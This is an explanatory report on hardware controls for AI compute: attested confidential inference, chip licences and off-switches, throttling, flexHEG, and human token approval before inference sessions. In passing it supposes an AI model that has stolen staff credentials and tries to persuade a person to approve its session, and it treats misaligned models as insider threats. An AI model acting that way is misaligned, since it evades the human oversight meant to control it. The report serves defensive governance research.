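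*private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes a similar service from Meta, which processes WhatsApp messages for its AI features. Google also has one, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* argues that outsiders can hardly verify it because Google has released neither the source code nor a compiled version.

A much smaller company, sol pbc, has published a clear account of such a check. It makes a journal application and rents protected machines from Microsoft for customers whose computers can't run its AI model. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain that the application on the customer's device verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh record of the software the machine started, and the GPU's evidence. It also rejects processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the application sends nothing and has no fallback. The expected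 values are part of the open-source application, so the company can't change what it accepts without issuing a new release to everyone.

None of this guarantees that the approved software is free of bugs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents in November 2026 involving companies that sell TEE-protected inference. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code by exploiting flaws in the company's own software and in the serving program inside the TEE.

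A strict check by the user's device might have rejected the Phala server, but it would probably have accepted NEAR AI's, since the flawed program was the one the company meant to run. Volunteers at teemoon, which makes an application for NEAR AI, had been reviewing the published software for months. They had reported that some controls lacked a password, but they missed the two flaws the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Publishing code helps find mistakes only if someone reviews it, and here volunteers did most of the reviewing.

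### The cost in speed

Whether companies accept these protections depends partly on how much they slow the servers. Slowdowns reported in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to nearly 40%, mostly because the tests measured different chips and software.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing low overhead, but they also report high overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older chip in Google's cloud.

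| Test | Chips | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | About 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

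Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed. The table divides by the normal speed, as most readers would expect. Users would also notice the wait for the first token, which grew by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. The machine had secure boot switched off, so the benchmark measures speed but does not test a complete security setup.

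The B200 results show that protection hardly affects the arithmetic inside a GPU but slows communication. Each handover of a task from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test that copied the pattern of a language model, each step of text generation needed about 181 handovers. When the tasks were sent one by one, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single task, the ratio fell to 1.04. vLLM makes this kind of recording when it starts up.

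Poorly adapted software can reduce performance far more than the hardware requires. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 35% to 39% on a single GPU when they used the standard release of SGLang, another serving program, and sent tasks one by one. After changes to the software, the loss was under 1%. The loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to remove, which is why eight B200s lost more than four.

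Other tests also show that the fixed overhead matters less under heavy use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports performance losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as the server handled larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. The 2025 study also ran Llama2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors alone, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased response times by less than 20%.

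NVIDIA itself measured a loss of 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300, which is consistent with the better-tuned tests. A large model on current chips with adapted software will probably lose a few per cent. A small model on one H100 may lose more, and Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity before testing the real workload.

Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted data enters each B200 at about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading a model that fills the chip's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take at least 18 seconds. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes. A locked model also has to wait for the key service and for its file to be decrypted. These delays would be negligible for a provider that loads a model once a week but noticeable for one that swaps models all day.

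### What customers can buy

Ansari looked for these protections in the documentation of four large providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Vertex AI) and Amazon (Bedrock), as it stood on 22 May 2026. None offered TEE-protected inference through the interface customers use to send requests to a model. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines on which customers could build a service, but customers couldn't request that answers from Gemini, Google's own model, come from an attested server. Ansari attributed the gap to the companies' product decisions, since the technology existed, and thought a regulator could require such a service within two or three years.

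OpenAI, one of the four, began to change within six months. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced Private Inference in September and started testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and OpenAI is not supposed to be able to read them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price (*OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026). Ansari's finding is therefore out of date for a few OpenAI customers, but it still describes what everyone else could get from the company.

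The same article describes a new Anthropic service that stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This gives customers control over stored records, but does not by itself let them check the server that runs the model.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company outside Ansari's sample, moved earlier, adding confidential computing in September to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate inference service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the company planned to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data.

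A provider that can't read prompts can't easily look for misuse. OpenAI's companion product, described in *our commitment to zero data retention*, runs an automated safety review and sends the full alert to the customer. OpenAI learns only the category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. A company that misuses the model would therefore receive the full alert about its own misuse.

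These products mainly protect customers' data from the provider. Methods for protecting a provider's secret model when it runs on a customer's own machines are less developed so far. In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Microsoft's Lahiri (2026) advises organisations to verify such machines before releasing models or credentials to them. The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to standardise this procedure.

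### A locked model, and little control over the server

Key release achieves only one of the three kinds of restriction, the locked model. None of the designs above makes a server refuse other work, so the hosting firm that failed attestation in the example could still load a freely available model. The services that users can check restrict the operator even less, since an operator who changes the software loses only the customers whose devices detect the change.

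Having to renew the key works something like a permit, but only for the locked model. An owner could also attach other conditions to the key, such as running approved software that logs use or reports how much computing the model consumes, as in the Future of Life Institute's demonstration. The operator has to accept these conditions for as long as he runs that model, but he can escape them by giving up the key and restarting the server with different software.

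The lock also protects only encrypted copies, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that readable weights normally exist outside any TEE when training ends. They add that a thief could keep an encrypted copy and hope to obtain the key years later.

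## Chips that stop without a valid licence

A chip licence is stricter than a locked model because the accelerator itself stops or slows down when the licence expires, regardless of which model the operator wants to run. Researchers have published several versions since 2024. Most meter only how much the chip computes. The more ambitious ones try to check what it computes, which is much harder.

### Licences delivered by a firmware update

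The security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024 would check a chip's licence and also block the chip if its firmware was out of date, so an owner could not put off a security patch. CNAS compared the licence to the product keys that unlock paid software, and expected either the manufacturer or a regulator to renew it. Manufacturers could start before new hardware was ready, with a firmware update for chips exported to places where smuggling was likely. They could then design later chips to show signs of tampering, and eventually to resist it.

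Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out a possible design for the firmware version. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. An owner could request licences by email. Each licence is a small signed file that gives the chip's number, the licence's serial number and the number of clock cycles allowed. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

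The chip would use a licence like this:

1. The chip starts, and secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's permanent memory. The chip number must match, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence used before, the allowance must be sensible, and the regulator's signature must be valid.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
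4. If there is one, the firmware records its serial number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and goes back to step 2.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they track time closely and every AI chip can count them. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, such as energy, memory transfers or multiplications, and note that several meters together would be harder to falsify. A finer meter could single out certain kinds of work, but Petrie only wanted to turn chips on and off.

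The scheme depends heavily on the chip's memory. Without a record of the licences it has used, the chip would accept the same one indefinitely. It also has to reject firmware from before the licensing rule, which still carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. Chips with rollback protection do this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 already had the essential features, but he was unsure how much protected memory was free. It might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one bit and a chip had 100 free, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. The chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers off, so an honest owner could lose many days of permitted use by restarting it. Alternatively, the chip can send a new request containing random data every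 time it starts.

Owners could also hoard licences if they expected the regulator to refuse them new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attested proof that an owner has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

He estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and, in the best case, twelve until deployment. He thought the job was probably simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as NVIDIA did in 2021, because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of work from another. He acknowledged that firmware alone would be vulnerable to physical attack, but hoped these attacks would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. He left open which regulator would issue licences, but argued against letting chip makers decide, because they would worry about bad publicity when they refused one.

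The twelve months ran out in spring 2025. That March, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still recommended building periodic authorisation into firmware. It presented this modestly, as a measure to use alongside export controls to reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

### Ten thousand small switches

Firmware puts the whole check in one place, so one successful attack there could unlock the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, would each control a simple piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a junction that sends data left or right depending on its address. If the block has no authorisation, the junction stops working and the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around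 them, and repeat this for each chip.

When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce. The chip outputs the nonces, and its owner sends them to the licence issuer, who signs a licence for each one. Each block checks the signature on its licence against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance by a set amount. The allowance then falls by one with each operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops its piece of logic again.

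This avoids some of the firmware scheme's problems. The block accepts only a licence for the nonce it has just generated, so it doesn't need a record of old licences, and stockpiling licences is pointless. The main design also keeps no secret on the chip to extract, since the public key it stores can't be used to sign licences.

The blocks stop by default because nobody can be sure of delivering an order to stop. Suppose the police learn that thieves have taken an inference server and ask the manufacturer to switch it off. The server may be in an unknown building, disconnected from the internet and shielded from radio signals. The blocks would still stop, because the thieves can't produce a licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that withholding a licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's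 owner controls what information reaches it and can block any "stop" message.

The drawback is that the chip can't distinguish a refused licence from a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. A power cut would also reset every allowance to zero, so an honest operator would need new licences before the server could do any work.

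The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates at about four transistors a gate. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors a block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Another of his estimates contains an error. If a block generated a nonce that already had a licence, the owner could reuse that licence. Petrie puts the chance of a match at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. His footnote gets that number from 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, but those factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. (The larger number would fit 10,000 blocks per chip, as in the area estimate.) The corrected chance is about 10⁻²⁶, so his conclusion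 that the risk is negligible still holds.

Under the same assumptions, an issuer that licenses 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips twice a day has to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it needs ten times as many. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research problem. The nonces also have to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and expects some resistance from operators who keep their machines off the internet to prevent leaks.

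The embedded off-switch exists only as a design, and Petrie would need substantial help from a leading chip designer to build it. The extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop a lawful owner's chip. He treats who authorises use as outside the paper's scope, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options, perhaps with several parties signing together. He also leaves licences for particular model weights to future work, so the current design only permits or blocks use of the chip.

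### Slowing the chip down

Ansari reports that under RAND's version of offline licensing, a GPU with a lapsed licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues studied ways to slow a chip down. They consider a full shutdown too drastic because it also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 and cut back different parts of its memory system, down to an eighth of the normal resources. Shrinking the shared cache, a fast memory on the chip, slowed the processing of prompts by up to 80% but hardly affected the generation of answers. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed the generation of answers but hardly affected the processing of prompts. Their four preferred controls would need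 fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, and the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second.

A stolen server's usefulness to a thief depends on how much its chips slow down without a valid licence. At 1% of normal speed, a server with eight accelerators would do less work than one unrestricted accelerator. At 20%, it could still do the work of about one and a half, enough to run a large model for a few users.

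Ma and Forzani addressed a different threat, an AI system that misbehaves on its owner's hardware. In that case, a slowdown could give people time to investigate. Unlike an expiring licence, however, their mechanism needs a trigger. They suggest either a detector on the chip, which depends on advances in understanding what models are doing, or a signed command from a trusted authority, which they accept an adversary might try to block.

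### A processor that checks the work

Most of the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, is about a more ambitious device called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple came up with the original idea. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and everything outside and could inspect the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The manufacturer could also set it to destroy the AI chip.

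The guarantee processor's firmware can contain rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model, or a requirement that a powerful model run only with certain safeguards. The processor blocks work that breaks these rules. The power to change them could belong to the chip's owner, to a group of states, or to somebody in between. New rules would arrive as signed updates. An owner might not install a stricter rule, so the processor could also stop the chip unless it received an update every three months or so.

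Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a chip's work is difficult to check because an accelerator viewed in isolation may seem to be doing only standard matrix multiplication, whatever the purpose of the larger computation. They would like the operator's software to declare each calculation and data transfer, and the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample to check the declarations. They suggest using a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU for this. Software that runs a simple model for a fixed number of steps could declare everything in advance. Many large models, however, use different parts for different inputs, so the software would have to declare those calculations as it ran.

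Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the network card, which handles data arriving from other servers, to avoid waiting for new AI chips. This suits training better than inference, because a model that fits in one server can answer questions without sending its intermediate results over the network. The card would then handle mainly prompts and answers. The card could also read the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

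Ansari describes how much performance a chip would lose by routing all its data through a guarantee processor as an open question. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one part of this overhead. They say encrypting all the traffic between GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's. Their estimate excludes the computing power needed for any checks.

Some rules would be impossible to write, because a chip performs the same calculations whether the user of a model is looking for security flaws to fix or to exploit. Dalrymple originally hoped for chips that would enforce agreed rules automatically without ever reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not do this, partly because malicious intent isn't visible on a chip and partly because nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for an automatic test. They also thought that new devices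 would need occasional physical inspection, and therefore a register of their owners and locations. They suggest that using flexHEG only to produce evidence, without forced updates, is probably the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. Such a chip could prove what it had done but would not stop its owner from doing something else, unless the owner had bound himself to a rule beforehand.

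### What would still run without a licence

Petrie and colleagues discuss a fallback for chips that do require a licence. When the licence lapsed, the chip would run only work on a short, permanently allowed list. This list, which they compare to a bill of rights, would limit the power of whoever issues licences. It might include any work on a cluster of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as particular models, with particular safeguards, that an authority had signed as safe. If the authority signed the most popular models, they note, most inference chips could operate without a licence, and only people who wanted to do something else would need to apply for one.

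Among the published designs with any technical detail, this one is closest to the approved list of models described at the start. It might not stop the thief who steals a server and loads a downloaded model. If the model is on the signed list, it runs with its safeguards in place. If it isn't, whether it runs depends on whether one server qualifies for the small-cluster exemption, and the report gives no size limit. An exemption that covered a single server with eight accelerators would allow most of what the thief might want to do.

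Permanent permission also means that an authority could not withdraw its approval of a model from chips already in use. It might sign a model in January and discover in June that the model can help people make weapons. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also warn that bugs in the permanent rules would be hard to fix, because an owner who benefited from a bug could decline the update.

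### Chips that would load only certified models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes making the approved list the main rule, so that a GPU would load a model only if it came with a safety certificate. The post proposes this because companies that keep their weights private can monitor how people use their models, but nobody can monitor the use of weights that anyone can download. It compares the certificates to those that independent authorities issue for websites, which let a browser recognise a properly encrypted site.

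The post acknowledges a weakness in that comparison: engineers can reliably test whether a site encrypts its traffic, but not whether a model is safe. It therefore falls back on a simpler check, that the model is an unaltered copy of what its developer released. This would exclude versions retrained to remove the safeguards, but also the harmless variants that researchers and hobbyists make every day. It also wouldn't help if the original release was unsafe. The suggested compromise is to apply the rule only to models above some level of danger, but then somebody has to measure the danger, which is the problem the simpler check was meant to avoid.

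The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to run work on its GPUs. A commenter replied that it would be better to build the check into the chip, as Apple does to keep unsigned software off its devices, and passed on an expert's warning that NVIDIA's attestation has had little testing and may well contain a flaw. The location matters a great deal because the person the rule is meant to restrain has full control of the server's software. But a check in the chip is also difficult, as Petrie and Aarne's remark about matrix multiplication suggests. When a server splits a model across eight accelerators, each receives only blocks of numbers, and something has to establish that together they make up an approved model.

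Checking the file would also take time. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. At that rate, a model that filled the 2.3 terabytes of memory in a DGX B300 would take more than an hour to hash. The paper proposes hashing on the GPU instead, so this objection is probably the easiest to overcome.

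The post presents a proof of concept that uses the protected mode of AMD's server processors, because CUDA's code is not public. But it treats NVIDIA's motives as a bigger obstacle than the engineering. NVIDIA earns its money by selling GPUs, so it has little reason to limit what its customers can run on them.

### How close any of this is

| Design | What it checks | Hardware change | Maturity | Published time estimate |
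|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | A current licence and current firmware | A hardened module on each AI chip | Proposal; current chips have some of the parts | 18 months to 4 years to develop |
| Firmware offline licensing | A licence for a number of clock cycles | None, if the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory | Paper design | 3 months for a proof of concept; 12 months to deploy |
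| Embedded off-switch | A new licence for every block | Thousands of small circuits within the chip | Paper design | No figure; new hardware "typically takes years" |
| flexHEG | The work itself, against updatable rules; a licence if required | A guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure | A prototype that measures power use | 2 to 4 years if easy to integrate; 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into the chip |
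| Certified models only | A certificate for the model | None in CUDA; a new chip for the stronger version | A proof of concept on AMD processors | None |

These estimates don't all cover the same stages. The CNAS figure covers development, and Ansari cites another four years before enough chips in use would have the feature. The longer flexHEG estimate includes the time to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop mattering at the frontier of AI development. The count begins only when a manufacturer starts work.

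For inference, even 7.9 years may be too short. A chip too old to train the newest models can still run them, or run last year's models well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about flexHEG, that older chips would keep operating for years with few or no guarantees.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres companies were planning. Under their faster estimate, a project started in April 2025, when they published, would finish between 2027 and 2029. A year after they published, Ansari still classed both flexHEG and hardware off-switches as technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

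Firmware licensing is the quickest route and could reach many chips already in use. But secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer would have to cooperate. Owners would also have to cooperate, by installing an update that lets someone else stop their machines. Petrie suggested that if governments could not compel owners to install it, they could make the update a condition of favourable treatment in future chip purchases, or of keeping the warranty.

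## Human approval before a session starts

None of the licence schemes in the last section requires human review. Petrie's embedded off-switch could require billions of signatures a day, which only a program could produce. Human approval would add a stricter condition by requiring someone with a physical token to act before the server could begin a session, which is a limited period of work.

### What changes when hardware does the checking

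Multi-factor authentication means logging in with at least two kinds of evidence, typically something the person knows, such as a password, and something the person has. A thief who learns the password still lacks the second factor. IBM's guidance lists one-time codes, push notifications, physical security keys and biometrics such as fingerprints as the common second factors.

Software normally checks for approval, so whoever controls the software can switch the check off. If hardware enforced the rule, the server would not start until its circuits had verified a fresh signature from somebody's token. An intruder in another country who had every password and controlled the operating system still could not begin a session. Neither could a program acting alone, including an AI model that had obtained staff credentials, though the model could try to persuade a person to touch the token. Thiergart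 and colleagues count misaligned models as a form of insider threat, but their draft doesn't yet include measures specifically for them.

The rule would also hinder a thief who steals a server to run a downloaded model. Unplugging the server to move it ends the session, and if every start needs approval, the thief can't begin another without the token unless he defeats the hardware.

### Identity, presence and consent

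A touch on a token proves presence, meaning that a person did something at that moment. Proof of identity establishes who is approving. Neither establishes informed consent, which requires the person to know which workload they are approving and agree to it.

FIDO2, the open standard behind most modern security keys, checks identity and presence separately. A website sends the key a nonce. The key waits for a touch, then signs the nonce together with a flag recording the touch. Another flag records whether the key checked a PIN or fingerprint. Someone who steals a key without knowing its PIN can prove presence but not identity.

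Presence here means presence at the key, which may be far from the server. For example, RAND's 2024 guidance on securing model weights allows staff at its second security level to do sensitive work remotely over an encrypted connection, so an approver could touch the key at home.

Neither mark identifies a workload. To identify one, the signed message would have to include the model's name, perhaps as the hash of its weights, and the person would need an accurate description of the model. Most security keys have no screen, so the description would appear on an ordinary computer. An intruder who controlled that computer could display a hospital's diagnostic model while submitting a different one for approval. Even on an uncompromised computer, the approver would have to trust the name beside the hash, since nobody can recognise a model from its hash.

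Inference adds a further difficulty because the prompts come after the approval. Someone who approves 12 hours of access to a general-purpose model does so without knowing what users will ask it.

### What anyone has proposed

Nobody appears to have published a design that requires a person with a physical token to start each inference session, whether it is called hardware multi-factor authentication or something similar. A few published ideas come close.

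IBM recommends an extra check "before allowing sensitive operations, processes or even AI algorithm execution", to limit the damage from stolen credentials and similar attacks. This is the closest wording to human approval before a session starts, but a one-time code or a push notification would satisfy it, and the check could be ordinary software.

In *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* (Chong, 2026), the security-key maker Yubico announced that members of one OpenAI cybersecurity programme must log in to ChatGPT with credentials held in hardware. This requirement protects their accounts but does not control whether the server may start.

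In *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) calls for verifiable human authorisation of agents, the AI programs that take actions for a user. This check applies to what the software does once it is running.

### Approval for access to the weights

The most detailed published rules on human approval protect model weights from theft. RAND describes five security levels, with stricter human checks at each successive level.

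At the second level, anyone who works directly with the weights, or with code that can reach them, must authenticate with a hardware security key for every action, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. At the third level, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights, and at most 20 people can make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for example through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight.

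RAND applies the third-level controls to accessing the weights "rather than using them for inference", and assumes the public will use the model indirectly all day. Copying a model's weights is rare enough to justify a meeting, but starting a server is too routine for one.

Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people for any command a company designates, especially commands involving protected models and the keys that guard them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of the draft's five internal clearances. The company would enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by using an approval system that requires both. Under the draft, the company decides whether starting an inference server is one of the designated commands.

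### Several keyholders

Quorum approval extends the two-person rule to larger groups, so a permission is valid only if enough keyholders act together. Petrie recommends it for the keys that sign chip licences, because if a single key were enough to sign any licence, a thief who stole it could issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch. He also recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

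Petrie wants encrypted backups of the signing keys kept in several places, because the chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy.

The size of the quorum affects both risks. If any three of five keyholders can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys, and the issuer can lose two and still issue licences. If all five must sign, the thief needs all five, but losing one key prevents any licence from being issued. In general, when k out of n keyholders must act, k of them can misuse the power and n − k + 1 can block its use.

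No committee of keyholders could review every licence, because each block would need two a day, the same rate as with 12-hour sessions. People would have to approve something less often and let software do the rest, which is how the internet's most important signing key is protected.

### The key at the root of the internet

The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at one key, the root zone key signing key. ICANN, which coordinates the system, calls this key the "trust anchor" in *Inside the Room* (2026). People use it only at scheduled ceremonies, about once a quarter.

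Verisign, which maintains the root zone, describes the arrangements in an article on CircleID (2023). The key sits inside hardware security modules, which staff keep in locked safes inside locked rooms. Trusted representatives of the internet community have credentials on smart cards, which staff lock in individual deposit boxes. The signing laptop runs from a read-only disc. Participants follow a long script, and witnesses initial the steps and note the time as they are done.

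The ceremony on 12 August 2026 took place in El Segundo, California. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs these events, set aside four hours for it and kept the following day in reserve (*Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). Afterwards IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the computer's logs and a copy of its operating system, so anyone can check whether the ceremony followed the script.

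Those four hours produced signatures for a second key, which machines use to sign the root zone's records from October to December. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) record the same work for the two preceding quarters. Each of these ceremonies took place seven to nine weeks before the quarter it covered, leaving time to try again if one failed.

Even with this much preparation, ceremonies rarely follow the script exactly. In a post on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a crypto officer (one of the trusted representatives) described the first ceremony in their two years in the role that had no exceptions to the script.

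The ceremonies show that several people can jointly control an important key while a global service runs without interruption. But the participants approve one small, predictable thing, weeks ahead. The equivalent for AI would be a quarterly meeting to approve a list of models, which software would then start as needed. That would be useful, but nobody would approve individual sessions.

### Fourteen approvals a minute

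An operator running 10,000 inference servers with 12-hour sessions would need two approvals per server each day, or about 14 a minute in total. Even at five seconds per approval, one person working without a break couldn't keep up. If approvers spent a minute reading each request, the 20,000 daily approvals would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Requiring two people to approve each session would double that time.

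If each approval covered 1,000 servers, the number of approvals would fall to 20 a day, and a small team could spend half an hour on each one. But a single mistake would then release 1,000 servers for 12 hours.

This trade-off has a simple form. Let N be the number of servers, T the session length in hours and g the number of servers that one approval covers. Then:

approvals per day = 24N ÷ (g × T)

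server-hours released by one wrong approval = g × T

Their product is always 24N, or 240,000 for this operator, so cutting the number of approvals to a tenth makes the largest possible mistake ten times as large.

| Session length | Servers per approval | Approvals per day | Most that one wrong approval releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 240,000 | 1 server-hour |
| 12 hours | 1 | 20,000 | 12 server-hours |
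| 7 days | 1 | About 1,430 | 168 server-hours |
| 12 hours | 1,000 | 20 | 12,000 server-hours |
| 7 days | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | 168,000 server-hours |

Approvals that cover the same number of server-hours can pose different risks. The operator could also get down to 20 approvals a day by approving servers one at a time for 500 days each. A mistaken approval would then affect only one server, but that server could run for well over a year. With grouped 12-hour sessions, a mistaken approval affects 1,000 servers and expires the same day. If somebody notices the mistake after an hour, the session still runs for the other 11 hours unless the operator has a separate way to halt the machines.

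These figures are also a minimum, because they assume that every session runs its full length. A server that reloaded its model before its session ended might need another approval. Requests also wouldn't arrive evenly. After a power cut, all 10,000 servers could need approval at once, and ten people spending a minute on each would take nearly 17 hours to restart them all.

### Approval by habit

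If one request a month were improper, the approvers in this example would together see about 600,000 requests for every improper one. Most approvers could work for years without a reason to refuse a request, and reading carefully would only make the queue longer.

The best-known evidence that people give in to repeated requests comes from login prompts on phones. In September 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. The hacking group Lapsus$ and the group behind the SolarWinds breach had already used the same trick, according to a press report that RAND cites.

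A security key largely prevents this if its owner has to touch it at the computer where they are logging in, because a stranger's request never reaches the key. An approver responsible for thousands of distant servers would have the same problem as the contractor, because requests would arrive from elsewhere and the approver could not easily tell which ones were expected.

These incidents show that people do wrongly approve requests, but not how often. There seems to be no published measurement of how often people wrongly approve the start of an AI server, which is unsurprising because nobody is known to run a system that asks them to. It is reasonable to guess that 14 requests a minute would lead to careless approval, but this has not been established.

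A second approver may add little protection if they simply trust the first. If each person misses one bad request in ten, the pair would miss one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten when the second approves whatever the first approves. RAND's 24-hour delay gives more people a chance to object, but it is twice as long as a 12-hour session. An operator could use the delay for work planned the day before, but not for a server that has just crashed.

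### Coercion and insiders

The token produces the same signature whether its owner is willing, deceived or frightened. RAND notes that even minor criminals can learn where an employee lives and threaten violence, while a state can jail people or threaten their families. Often an attacker won't need such severe coercion. He can pay for a small favour that seems harmless, then threaten to expose the employee unless the favours continue. He can also pretend to represent a cause that the employee already believes in.

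With a quorum, the attacker has to find several such people. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as this threat demands. Under their draft, people with the highest clearance would be rescreened every 13 months.

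Colleagues may notice behaviour that a token can't detect. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. A second approver who works beside the first has some chance of noticing such behaviour, while one who only receives requests on a screen has very little.

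### Emergencies

The same government guidance tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvers when public safety depends on an immediate response. If a hospital's diagnostic server crashes at night and the second approver doesn't answer the phone, the hospital has to wait or use an override.

Overrides are a known weakness. According to RAND, systems that require several approvers commonly have a route for urgent access without proper authorisation, and organisations often neglect the security of these routes. RAND also describes how an attacker might deliberately disrupt a critical service, expecting staff to bypass their own defences in the rush to restore it.

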